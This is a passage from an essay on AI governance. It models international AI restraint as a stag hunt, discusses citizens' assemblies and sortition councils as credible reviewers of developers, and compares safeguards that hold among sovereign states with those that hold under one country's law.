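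The more hunters there are, the more reliable each one has to be. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and a hunter who stays gets nothing if any companion leaves. With one companion, staying is worthwhile if the companion is at least 40 per cent likely to stay. With five companions who decide independently, each has to be at least about 83 per cent likely to stay, because 0.83⁵ is roughly 0.4. Inspections that all sides trust could raise those chances enough for everyone to stay.

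Landemore and Tang add that evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. They want a witness that all sides find credible, and propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 4, a government would do better by breaking the agreement, and knowing that its rivals were keeping to it would make cheating more attractive. It would then take a penalty to change the government's mind. Landemore and Tang have good reason to think the lead is worth less than it seems, since a dangerous model could harm the winner too. But a government that doubts the danger will put a higher value on winning.

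### Which safeguards need a common polity

Some ways of protecting reviewers work among parties linked only by an agreement, but others depend on an authority that the members cannot simply ignore.

| Safeguard | Among sovereign states | Among developers under one country's law |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from an agreed pool | Works once they have agreed on the pool | Works, and the law can set the pool |
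| Money paid in advance | Works until it runs out | Works, and a levy can replace it |
| Published findings | Works if the agreement allows publication | Works, and the law can forbid suppression |
| Staggered terms | Fails if members can block replacements | Works if the law provides for vacancies |
| Equal seats | Possible, but gives small states great weight | Unreliable, because ownership changes |
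| Majority decisions that bind the losers | Works only while the losers choose to comply | Works if the law gives the decisions force |
| Compulsory funding | Members can refuse to pay | A court can order payment |

Developers in one country are much easier to bind than states, because they already live under a government that can supply what the Articles of Confederation lacked. A statute can define which companies count as developers, charge them a fee and send disputes to ordinary courts. It can also cover every developer that sells models in its territory, as the EU's AI Act does, so moving its headquarters abroad need not free a developer from review.

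Developers have less reason to object to having no legislature of their own than it might seem. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* states that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules for AI. If that is right, developers do not need one. They can give evidence, nominate experts or hold a minority of board seats, while the public's elected representatives decide how much power the board has.

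A proposal for choosing citizens by lot shows how much a federal government can add to a council's influence over developers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public. A developer could ignore all three, but it would lose access to federal contracts that required one of them.

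Organisers could draw a world assembly by lot in much the same way, although many countries lack a reliable list of residents. Giving developers a reason to listen would be harder. Frazier's council can rely on the US government's purchasing power, while a world assembly would have to persuade individual governments to attach conditions to their own contracts. A few willing governments could start doing this without a world federation, but a developer whose main customers were elsewhere could still refuse the conditions.
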